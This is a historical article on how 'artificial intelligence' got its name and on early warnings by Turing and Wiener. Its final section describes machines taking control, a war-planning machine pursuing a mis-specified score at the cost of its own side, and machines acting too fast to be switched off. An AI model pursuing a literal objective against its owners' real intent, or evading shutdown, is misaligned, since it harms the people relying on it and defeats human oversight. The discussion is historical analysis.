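# The term "artificial intelligence" and the warnings of AI's pioneers, from 1955 to 2026

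## Thinking machines before the field had a name

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field in which researchers try to make machines do what would require intelligence in people. The term also covers the systems they build. The American mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues used the name in a 1955 research proposal. By then scientists had been arguing about thinking machines for about a decade, and some whose work had made the machines possible were already uneasy about where they might lead. Later researchers have given similar warnings, and others of equal standing have rejected them.

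"Pioneer" here means a researcher whose technical work founded the field or one of its main methods. Pioneers are worth hearing because of this work, since someone who devised a method presumably knows something about how it behaves. The British mathematician Alan Turing and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener qualify, though both did their main work before the field had its name. So do McCarthy and, much later, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed methods that today's systems use. Company heads and public figures without such work do not. The British admiral Louis Mountbatten, for example, gave an early public warning but doesn't count as a pioneer. In the autumn of 1946 he spoke of an "electronic brain" and a "revolution of the mind", and told scientists to stop disclaiming responsibility for what their inventions did, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in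 *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946).

### Four kinds of harm

People who warn about AI have very different harms in mind, and it is quite possible to take one seriously and dismiss another.

Misuse occurs when a system does what its user wants and the user wants something bad. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) points out that programs able to pass for human could trick people into giving up secrets, or spread misinformation. The same ability threatens jobs even when no one intends harm, because an employer may replace a worker with a program if no one would notice the difference.

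Automation is unjust or careless when an institution lets a machine's error, or its bias against some group, determine how a person is treated. *The computer got it wrong*, a history thesis (Searson, 2022), opens with Robert Williams, a Black man whom Michigan police arrested outside his home in January 2020. Facial recognition software had linked him to a surveillance photograph of a shoplifter. The police detained him overnight. When he held the photograph beside his face, a detective said that the computer must have got it wrong.

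Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Turing and Wiener were among the first to raise it. It is hard to illustrate with real cases because the warnings usually concern machines more capable than those that existed at the time. Loss of control also needs different remedies from a case like Williams's. A rule against arresting anyone on a software match alone might have spared him, but it would do nothing about a machine that nobody could switch off.

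### The first electronic computers

In the early 1940s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The US Army had a backlog of calculations, mostly for artillery trajectories, and paid J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly at the University of Pennsylvania to build a machine to do them. They unveiled the machine, ENIAC, in February 1946. It used about 18,000 vacuum tubes as fast switches, and according to Communications of the ACM's *ENIAC Turns 75* it multiplied two ten-digit numbers in about 2.8 thousandths of a second. Newspapers and magazines called it a "Magic Brain" and a "Giant Brain".

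ENIAC was novel for its ability to branch as well as for its speed. The result of one calculation could determine which calculation it performed next. Penn Today, the university's news service, describes this as the ability to perform "if this, then that" operations. But the machine could not store its program internally. Six women programmed it by plugging in heavy cables and setting switches, which they had to do again for each new problem.

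A small machine at Manchester removed that obstacle on 21 June 1948, when it ran the first program that an electronic computer had held in its own memory, alongside its data. Changing the task now meant typing new contents into the memory, whereas rewiring ENIAC could take days. The University of Manchester's *The Baby* records that within days the machine was searching for the highest factor of 2<sup>18</sup> (262,144). The search took 52 minutes and about 2.1 million instructions.

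Some scientists took the idea of thinking machines seriously because a single machine could now carry out any procedure that someone managed to write down. Whether thinking was such a procedure was an open question, and several groups approached it in different ways.

### Automata, neurons and feedback

Automata theory, also called automata studies in the 1950s, is the mathematical study of abstract machines. A mathematician specifies such a machine by listing its possible states and the rules for moving between them, and ignores what it is made of. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gives a simple example of a machine that a small table describes completely. Its wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions.

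| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

Anyone who has the table and knows the starting position and the lever's movements can predict the wheel's position indefinitely. A digital computer can do the same by looking up each step. Turing concluded that a computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine of this type, and he called computers "universal" for that reason. The Manchester machine of 1950 was also of this type, but he estimated that it had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> states, compared with the wheel's three.

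Turing conceded that a brain is not obviously a machine of this type, because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He replied that a questioner who saw only typed answers could not exploit the difference. The physicist Douglas Hartree objected on other grounds. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* follows his dispute with Turing from 1946 to 1951 over whether computers can do only "whatever we know how to order" them to do. Turing answered that machines surprised him constantly. He had put a short program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next. This may prove less than he wanted, since a machine can be unpredictable without being intelligent, but it does show that being able to write a machine's instructions is different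 from being able to foresee its behaviour.

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch, who studied the brain, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, treated a neuron, or nerve cell, as a switch that either fires or stays silent. It fires when the number of inputs active at once reaches its threshold, unless an inhibiting input blocks it. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of one fires when either input is active, which is the logician's "or". If the threshold is two, the neuron computes "and". If the threshold is one and one of the inputs is inhibiting, it computes "this and not that".

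With these parts, McCulloch and Pitts could design nets for specific tasks. One of their nets reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment and cold if it stays there. The neuron for "cold" fires when the cold receptor has been active for two time steps in a row. The neuron for "heat" fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. They added that such nets, if they had a tape to write on, could compute exactly what can be computed by a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Turing had described in 1936. This provided a respectable argument for the idea of a thinking machine. If brains are nets of this sort, a computer can in principle do what a brain does. That is a large assumption, though. McCulloch and Pitts treated connections as fixed for most of their mathematics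 while believing that learning alters them, and they said that their formal substitutes for learning did not explain how learning actually happens.

Wiener came to the subject through gunnery. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gun has to point at where the plane will be. During the war he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict that position. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that it "never worked very well", but the work convinced them of the importance of feedback. In feedback, the difference between the intended result and the actual one guides the next action.

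*Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) illustrates this with a household thermostat. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it turns the heating up. When the room warms past 20 degrees, it cuts the fuel. It needs no information about the weather or the walls because it responds only to the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature.

Feedback can also make errors grow. Suppose the heating reacts late, so that each error produces an opposite error one step later, λ times as large. With λ at 0.5, a room two degrees too cold becomes one degree too warm, then half a degree too cold, and settles down. With λ at 1.5, the same room becomes three degrees too warm, then four and a half too cold, and the swings keep growing. Wiener calculates that, for a simple delay of this kind, the swings grow when λ is above 1.

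Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever fail in the same way, overshooting an object they reach for and swinging back and forth. Rosenblueth immediately recognised the condition as purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to regulate movement. Wiener took this as strong confirmation that voluntary movement depends on feedback. Engineers had used feedback in steam engines since the nineteenth century, but extending the analysis to animals and human purposes was new, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*. In 1947 Wiener's group named the field cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman". It is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with feedback at its centre.

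### Turing's test

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. In the parlour version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and later in the paper he described a version with a machine and a man. In what people now call the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and then decides which is which.

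Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Gonçalves (2024) argues in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that Turing never meant the game as a practical test. Turing's paper contains at least four versions of the game and omits details such as how many judges to use.

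Researchers have run Turing's test as an examination all the same. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) set no time limit, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo failed. Jones and Bergen kept to five minutes and analysed 1,023 games. Their judges picked GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model, as the human over a real person in 73% of its games. The model had instructions to play a shy young person who uses slang. Without them its rate fell to 36%, which still meets Turing's forecast, though about twenty-five years later than he predicted. Gonçalves would probably not accept the 73%, because he reads Turing as ruling out special coaching for the game.

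### Rules or learned connections

Turing considered how to build a machine that could play the imitation game. He estimated that writing the program by hand might take sixty people fifty years. He preferred to build a simple "child machine" and teach it, and the different ways he suggested of doing this roughly anticipate the two approaches that later divided the field.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as symbols and has programs reason over them using rules. Turing gave the example of a machine with logic built in. It stores the statements that its teacher has said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. It derives the order to do its homework from these statements and starts work. A person can read each step and, if the machine goes wrong, find and correct the false statement. But somebody has to supply the statements and the rules of inference, and much of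 what people know is hard to express as either.

A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The units descend from the neurons of McCulloch and Pitts. To teach a network to recognise cats, a programmer shows it a picture, compares its answer with the right one, and has the computer adjust every connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of pictures, the network usually does well on new ones. Nobody can find a rule about whiskers by reading the program, because no one wrote one and what the network has learned is spread across its connection strengths. Turing expected something like this of any learning machine, and wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

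Jones and Bergen tested both GPT-4.5, a neural network, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23% of its games. GPT-4o, another neural network, scored only 21% without a persona to play, so the results don't show a clean contrast between neural networks and hand-written rules.

The two approaches also attracted different people. Searson, drawing on the historians Ronald Kline and Paul Edwards, describes early AI researchers as working with symbols and psychology and hoping to create a mind in software. In this account, cyberneticians worked with continuous signals and the physiology of nerves, and hoped to build a brain in hardware. The neuron of 1943 does not quite fit this division, because it was both a piece of logic and a model of a nerve cell. Still, young researchers in the early 1950s did have to choose between "cybernetics"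 and "automata studies", and had no name for the whole subject. McCarthy and Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, used "automata studies" as the title of a collection of papers that appeared in 1956. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) notes that the collection called the imitation game "the Turing definition of thinking".

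## How the 1955 Dartmouth proposal named the field

McCarthy lost confidence in automata theory some years before he looked for another name. At Princeton, where he arrived as a graduate student in 1949, he told the mathematician John von Neumann about an idea for representing a brain and its surroundings as an automaton. Von Neumann urged him to write it up, but McCarthy decided the idea was bad because he saw no way to represent what a brain knows in the structure of such a machine. He told this story to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007).

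The collection that McCarthy edited with Shannon disappointed him too. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, a fellow student at Princeton, spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, and Shannon and McCarthy then began asking people for papers. McCarthy wanted a title that would attract work on intelligence, but Shannon thought anything other than "Automata Studies" was too flashy. McCarthy told the writer Pamela McCorduck, as quoted in Artzi's *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025), that most of the papers were automata theory in the narrowest sense, with little about language or playing games. He said he was so unenthusiastic that Shannon ended up doing the work. McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short set of recollections, calls many of the papers "pedestrian". But in 2007 he told Nilsson that he "really didn't have any right to complain", because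 the volume included Stephen Kleene's famous early paper on automata.

McCarthy moved to Dartmouth College in February 1955, and that month he approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer seminar for around ten people. He had heard that the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, had run a successful summer study. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, who was very unsure that the foundation would fund anything so visionary. This account comes from Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. She draws on the notes of her husband Ray, who took part in the workshop, as well as other participants' notes and the foundation's file.

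McCarthy then took a summer job at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, where he became convinced that the way to study intelligence was to program computers. Nathaniel Rochester, who ran information research there, joined the plan, as did Minsky and Shannon.

### The proposal of 31 August 1955

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought support for a "2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence". Shannon had founded information theory. Minsky, then at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells, and Rochester had helped to design the IBM 701 computer. McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics who had written his thesis on differential equations.

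The study rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. If this is true, researchers only have to write the descriptions and run them on a computer. The four gave no argument for the conjecture. Today's neural networks fit it in a way they may not have had in mind, since programmers describe exactly how a network learns but not what it learns. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, considers the conjecture characteristic of "classical AI", which applied logic, but he also finds seeds of the statistical and neural approaches in the proposal.

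The Dartmouth proposal listed seven topics, starting with automatic computers. It granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but said the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of them. That judgment now looks at least partly wrong, because the neural networks that dominate the field today needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1955.

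The second topic was how to program a computer to use a language. The four speculated that people do much of their thinking by manipulating words according to rules for reasoning and guessing. On this view, forming a generalisation means adopting a new word and rules that connect sentences containing it to other sentences. Someone who adopts the word "mammal", for instance, accepts that "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is a mammal", and that this implies "Rex has warm blood". The four admitted that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples.

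The proposal's third topic was neuron nets, where the problem was how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. The four credited McCulloch and Pitts, among others, with work on this problem, but thought the partial results so far needed more theory.

The fourth topic, the size of a calculation, concerned problems whose answers a machine can check. With a combination lock, for example, anyone can test one combination in seconds, but six digits allow a million combinations and twelve allow a trillion, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Researchers needed a way to measure a calculation's complexity in order to judge whether one method was more efficient than another. Shannon and McCarthy each had partial results.

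The fifth topic, self-improvement, took up three sentences. The four thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that existing schemes for doing this deserved further study, and that people could likely study the question abstractly too. They did not ask whether anyone could control such a machine. Self-improvement later became central to some warnings about loss of control, but in 1955 they treated it as an ordinary research problem.

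The sixth topic was abstraction. The four wanted to classify its types and find ways for machines to form abstractions from sensory data. The last topic was randomness and creativity. They guessed that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by including some randomness, which intuition has to guide. Rochester explained the need for guidance in his attached research plan. If a computer generated a random number once every 10,000 steps and executed it as an instruction, he wrote, the result would probably be chaos, and after a while the machine would attempt a forbidden operation or stop.

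The other three attached plans have little in common. Shannon wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and how to match simple model brains to simple environments before attempting anything as advanced as chess. Minsky proposed a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and explore solutions in that model before acting. McCarthy hoped to create an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself, as English speakers can.

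A well-known definition of the field also comes from this project, in a list of interested people that McCarthy circulated after the workshop. He described the problem as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a person did them. One copy of the proposal has this list at the end, so it is easy to mistake the definition for part of the 1955 text. Like Turing's test, the definition refers only to behaviour.

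### Half the money

The four asked for $13,500. Most of this was for salaries, at $1,200 each for six senior participants and $700 each for two graduate students. They expected IBM and Bell Laboratories to support their own people. (The items in the budget actually add up to $13,000.)

Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter to McCarthy of 30 November 1955, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called the grant "a modest gamble" and wrote that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly". The foundation had helped to fund Wiener's work on feedback in the 1940s, so it was used to unusual ideas about brains and machines.

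McCarthy's later memory was shaky. In 1987 he recalled asking for $15,000 and doubted that the project had spent all of the $7,500, but in another interview, quoted by Grace Solomonoff, he complained that the foundation had given far too little. He also believed that Oliver Selfridge, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had put his name to the proposal, but Selfridge is not among the four people named on it. McCarthy did warn readers in 1987 that he had not looked at any documents and that the subject needed a historian. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, later used unpublished archives to trace the origins of the conference and the complicated relationships among the three fields in his title.

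### The summer of 1956

According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, the workshop lasted roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August 1956. Minsky and another participant, Trenchard More, agreed with him, though accounts often say six weeks. In May McCarthy had sent Morison a list of eleven people and how long each would stay, but few of them kept to it.

| Planned stay | Participants | What happened |
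|---|---|---|
| Whole period | McCarthy, Minsky, Solomonoff, Bigelow, MacKay, Holland | McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff stayed throughout. Bigelow came for part of the time. MacKay and Holland did not come. |
| Four weeks | Shannon, Rochester, Selfridge | All three came at some point. More took Rochester's place for three weeks. |
| Two weeks | Newell, Simon | They came for a few days. |

Ray Solomonoff's list of people who came has twenty entries, including the mathematician John Nash and the cyberneticians W. Ross Ashby and Warren McCulloch. Between three and about eight people attended on a given day, and on the last Friday of July only McCarthy, More and the mathematician Abraham Robinson were there. The group met on the top floor of the mathematics department, where one afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary.

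Ashby spoke on 23 July about his homeostat, an electromechanical device with four units, each with a magnetic needle. When the machine was stable, the needles stayed in the centre. If a needle swung far enough to hit a stop, the machine changed some of its own connections, and it repeated this until it became stable. Solomonoff and More wrote down two problems. The homeostat had no memory of earlier solutions, so after it had learned to handle a second situation, relearning the first took as long as before. The time it needed also rose exponentially with the number of units, which suggested that a machine could adapt by feedback and still be far too slow for complicated tasks.

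Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, had worked with J. C. Shaw to design the Logic Theorist, a program to find proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the program treats reasoning as a search through a tree whose branches are sequences of possible operations. If ten operations are possible at each step, a six-step proof is one path among a million. The Logic Theorist used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to drop unpromising branches. If the heuristics leave only two operations at each step, the program has 64 paths to examine, but a heuristic may drop the branch that contains the proof.

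About six months before the workshop, Simon had told his students that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". He meant that they had successfully simulated the program on paper. They reported on this work at Dartmouth. *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of Ray Solomonoff's workshop papers, lists a three-part copy of their report that includes the program. According to Haigh, Newell claimed to have already solved many of the problems that others were still considering, which was an exaggeration. But McCarthy acknowledged in 1987 that while he and Minsky had theories, only Newell and Simon's team and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, had any results from computer programs.

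Minsky took the Logic Theorist rather casually. He had sketched a method for proving theorems in geometry and worked through it by hand in about an hour. A program would draw a diagram and try to prove only statements that were true in it, which would rule out many false leads. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry program by 1959.

The group never found a common project. McCarthy suggested chess on 7 August, but Ray Solomonoff recorded that Minsky was "very much against" it and that Shannon was not too enthusiastic about its relevance. Solomonoff spent the summer on a method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. He listed learning "how poor most thought in this field is" among the workshop's benefits. His method impressed Minsky, one of the few people in the group who had built a neural network. Minsky was moving towards symbolic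 AI, and he later wrote that the method completely replaced his older theories about how neural networks might learn.

### Rival names

Many of the participants resisted McCarthy's name for the field. Artzi quotes the historian Margaret Boden, who lists the alternatives as cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing and machine intelligence. Ray Solomonoff wrote "T.M.", for "thinking machine", in his notes, and in a 1950 letter he had described his main interest as cybernetics.

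Newell and Simon preferred the term "complex information processing" and kept using it for some years after the workshop. They had started work about two years before it and were already established, so they had little need for a new label. McCarthy recalled that they were also the only participants who studied human behaviour. This presumably mattered because a person working out a proof is processing information just as a program is, whereas "artificial" leaves the person out. McCarthy wrote in 1987 that the organisations that resisted the name "artificial intelligence" longest "also didn't contribute much to the subject". This is unfair if he meant to include Newell and Simon, who by his own account had more to show in 1956 than he did.

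Haigh points out that the new name came with a narrower idea of thinking. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book about computers, *Giant Brains* (1949), counted a machine as a mechanical brain if it could handle information, move it between its parts, and control the order of its operations flexibly. By that standard, thinking machines already existed. McCarthy and his colleagues reserved the word "intelligence" for harder things such as learning, forming concepts and using language. This was an ambitious goal for the future, and it implied that ordinary computers were not yet intelligent.

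### Why McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence"

McCarthy explained his choice of name several times, with different emphases. He told McCorduck, and repeated in 1987, that the modest title of "Automata Studies" had brought in the wrong papers, so for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", meaning to declare the goal openly.

McCarthy (1988) gave another reason in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, a mostly hostile review of a book about AI by sociologists and philosophers. He wrote that he had wanted to avoid association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, was misguided. He also didn't want to have to choose between taking Wiener "as a guru" and arguing with him. In 2007, he told Nilsson more plainly, "I had to call it something."

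These explanations are compatible, and McCarthy presented the wish to avoid cybernetics as only one of his reasons. His dislike of the title "Automata Studies" has better support as a reason, since he cited it repeatedly and the book does have that title. He made the remark about Wiener thirty-three years after the event, when he was annoyed with authors who he thought had made up influences on him, but it may well be true. In his 1955 research plan he had already dismissed the idea that applying trial and error directly to the link between a machine's senses and its movements could lead to very complicated behaviour, which is similar to his later complaint about feedback. Wiener is also not among the 47 people on his list of those interested in the subject.

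However, McCarthy did not keep cyberneticians away. The proposal credited McCulloch and Pitts for their nets. McCarthy and Shannon had suggested Ashby to Morison in June 1955, and the list of planned participants included Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener during the war. McCarthy seems to have been willing to hear from Wiener's colleagues as long as the meeting did not take place under Wiener's name. He never mentioned Wiener's warnings about machines when he explained his choice of name, so there is no good reason to think he picked it to get away from them.

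Grace Solomonoff describes "artificial intelligence" as partly a neutral choice. The phrase is neutral about methods, since a researcher could pursue artificial intelligence with logic, nerve nets or feedback, but it is not neutral about the goal. Haigh calls it a "brand" that researchers at a few elite institutions used to connect their work with lofty aims and to win support.

McCarthy thought the name worked. He recalled that when he and Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner for an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, Wiesner responded enthusiastically "rather than with a blank stare". In 2007 he added that Wiesner had promised to support six graduate students in mathematics and didn't know what to do with them, so he assigned them to the new project. This makes the name look less important.

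### Earlier uses of the phrase

McCarthy always said he might have heard the phrase somewhere, though he could never find out where. The four used it in the proposal without quotation marks or any other sign that it was new. Liberman takes this to mean that people were already using it in conversation, or that the four thought its meaning was obvious.

People had put the two words together before, usually to mean something else. The Folger Shakespeare Library's *Artificial Intelligence, 1588* describes a book in which John Harvey, an English physician and astrologer, asked how any "naturall or artificiall intelligence" could imitate a divine mystery. Harvey was attacking prophets who claimed to foresee disasters. Liberman says the phrase means roughly "expert understanding" in a 1792 commentary on Euclid. He also found it eight times in a 1907 book on the aristocracy, where it means a kind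 of unnatural trickery.

Two examples from the years just before the proposal are much closer to the modern meaning. *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025), an entry on the website Wordorigins, quotes an Edmond Hamilton story from the January 1951 issue of the magazine *Startling Stories*, in which a giant metal robot named Grag has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". In *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Fred Shapiro (2022) says he gave the *Oxford English Dictionary* its 1955 citation and had tried for years, almost without hope, to find an older one. In the same exchange, O'Toole (2022) suggested that McCarthy should keep the credit for naming the field, and that Hamilton was the first to apply the term to a fictional robot.

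Shapiro (2026) has since found an older example that describes a real computer project. In January 1947 the trade magazine *Paper Industry and Paper World* reported that "research into artificial intelligence" had resulted in a machine called Ace, with memory, judgement and choice. This was the Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory but nobody had yet built. McCarthy therefore did not invent the phrase, even in its modern sense, but he did make it the name of a field. If he half-remembered it, a science-fiction magazine seems a more likely source than a paper-industry one, but no one has shown that he read either.

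McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, and it was in the title of the Dartmouth proposal more than nine months before anyone arrived at the workshop. Many accounts give 1956 because they credit the name to the workshop. The Dartmouth, a student newspaper, reported in 2023 that scientists coined the term at the meeting in the summer of 1956. Dartmouth College's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* dates the birth of the field, rather than the name, to 1956, which is more defensible, although Newell and Simon were at work well before then. The mistake about the name matters because it suggests that the founders met and agreed on what to call their subject, when McCarthy had already chosen the name and had to defend it when they came.

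The phrase reached the general press within two years. On 16 April 1958 the *State Journal* of Lansing, Michigan, printed a forecast that by 2000 "artificial intelligence machines" would write letters, translate languages, cook, clean houses and drive cars.

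## The first warnings: Turing, Wiener and Good, 1950 to 1965

In 1951 Turing told British radio listeners that thinking machines might one day surpass people altogether. He spoke on the subject at least twice that year. The BBC broadcast his talk *Can digital computers think?* on 15 May, and at about the same time he gave a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. A panel responded to each guest, and its regular members included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

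### Turing expects machines to take control

Turing again based his case for thinking machines on the universality of computers. In the May broadcast he admitted that nobody yet had enough storage, or the right program, to imitate a brain. He guessed that this would take at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester computer. He compared the programmer to someone on a desert island who has to write about family life on Mars without enough paper. He still thought that machines would probably pass for people in typed conversation by the end of the century.

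Turing went further in the lecture, saying that once machines had begun to think, they would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, so presumably they could keep everything they learned, whereas each human generation has to start again. They could also talk to each other to sharpen their wits. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

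These reasons explain why machines might become cleverer than people, but not why they would then be in charge, since the cleverest people in a country seldom govern it. Turing referred his audience to *Erewhon*, a novel by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had argued in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. Butler's essay called for "war to the death" against machines and for destroying every one of them, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI. Turing repeated Butler's prediction but did not call for destroying the machines. He ended *Can Digital Computers Think?* by recommending that people try to build a thinking machine, because it would help them find out how they themselves think.

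He was also less sure in the broadcast that people would lose control. Perhaps they could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, but even then they would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this to the chance that pigs or rats might one day supersede us. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, he said, but nobody worries about it because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines was much closer, and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. That is a surprisingly distant limit for someone who thought a machine might pass for human by 2000 and that machines would overtake us soon afterwards.

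Turing made these remarks in the broadcast while explaining why people dislike the idea of thinking machines. He considered the dislike irrational and was not campaigning against such machines. But he also said that the danger "can give us anxiety", and he refused to offer the usual comfort that machines could never imitate some particular human trait.

### Wiener's early worries

Wiener was more worried about jobs at first. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) he expected "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought farm workers had some protection because they cover a lot of ground, grow varied crops and cope with the weather, though large farms were already relying more on machines to pick cotton and burn weeds.

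Wiener had also begun to worry that machines would follow instructions too well. In an essay he wrote for The New York Times in 1949, he predicted that machines would do what people ask rather than what they ought to ask. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor turned down two drafts and then wanted to combine them, but Wiener declined. The second draft already used the story of the monkey's paw, which he returned to in 1960 and 1964.

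In 1952 Wiener still sounded fairly calm. His paper of that year, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, said that machines endangered people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not through any will of their own. Samuel (1981), the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, quoted this approvingly in comments on the paper and contrasted it with Wiener's later writing. The contrast is smaller than Samuel thought, because the monkey's paw is also a story about human stupidity.

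### The monkey's paw

Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, at length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. A sergeant-major back from India shows an English couple a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The sergeant-major was the second, and he won't say what happened to him. He is about to throw the paw on the fire when the husband rescues it.

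| Wish | What happens | What the parents left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | Their son dies in an accident at the factory, and his employer sends £200 in sympathy. | He should be alive. |
| Their son back | Someone knocks, and they know it is their son, but not in the flesh. | He should come back as he was. |
| The ghost should go away | The story ends with this wish. | |

Wiener's point is that magic grants wishes literally, giving you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". An inheritance, a gift from an uncle and compensation for a death would all satisfy the parents' wish for £200, though the parents would have ranked them very differently. When they try to repair the damage with another wish, they make the same mistake again.

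Wiener expected machines, especially those that learn, to be literal in the same way. But literal-mindedness alone does not explain why things go so badly in the story, since an indifferent paw might just as easily have produced the uncle. The holy man who enchanted Jacobs's paw meant it to prove the folly of defying fate. If machines are to do similar harm without anyone wishing it, something else has to push them towards the bad outcomes.

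Wiener used a war game as an example. He wrote that a machine planning a war would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival. Suppose that the machine scores one point for each enemy city destroyed. One plan destroys 40 enemy cities and loses five of its own side's. Another destroys 41 and loses all of its own side's. The machine will choose the second plan, because it scores one point more and the score ignores the machine's own side's losses. Its owners can subtract points for those losses, but they also have to think of famine, disease and everything else they care about.

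He did not think this far-fetched. As far as he knew, the United States and the Soviet Union might both be considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used such weapons, so the machines would have to learn from games, and the people who wrote the rules might easily leave out the worst consequences. He gave no evidence that either government had such a plan.

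### Knowing when to stop a machine

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people could not rely on watching a machine and stopping it, because a machine that acts faster than they do can be out of their control even if it is no more intelligent. By the time a driver has noticed a danger and reacted, the car may already have hit the wall. The article appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960 and was based on a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December.

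Wiener made the point more precisely with an example from medicine. Some patients with a disease called locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up, because they can't sense their body's position and so don't know which muscles to use. Similarly, someone in charge of a fast machine can turn it off but "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is a better answer to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power than Turing's own, which was only that people would feel humbled.

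Wiener's more ordinary example is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold stock before discovering that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner fails because nobody compared production with demand, though six months was enough time to do so.

Wiener explained in 1964 that people usually get what they want through feedback, so they can turn back when a step goes wrong. The parents in Jacobs's story could not, because nothing happened between the wish and the knock at the door. If a machine acts too quickly for anyone to interfere, or if nobody can inspect it until it has finished, its designers have to foresee everything. He had written in 1960 that in such cases "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one people actually want.

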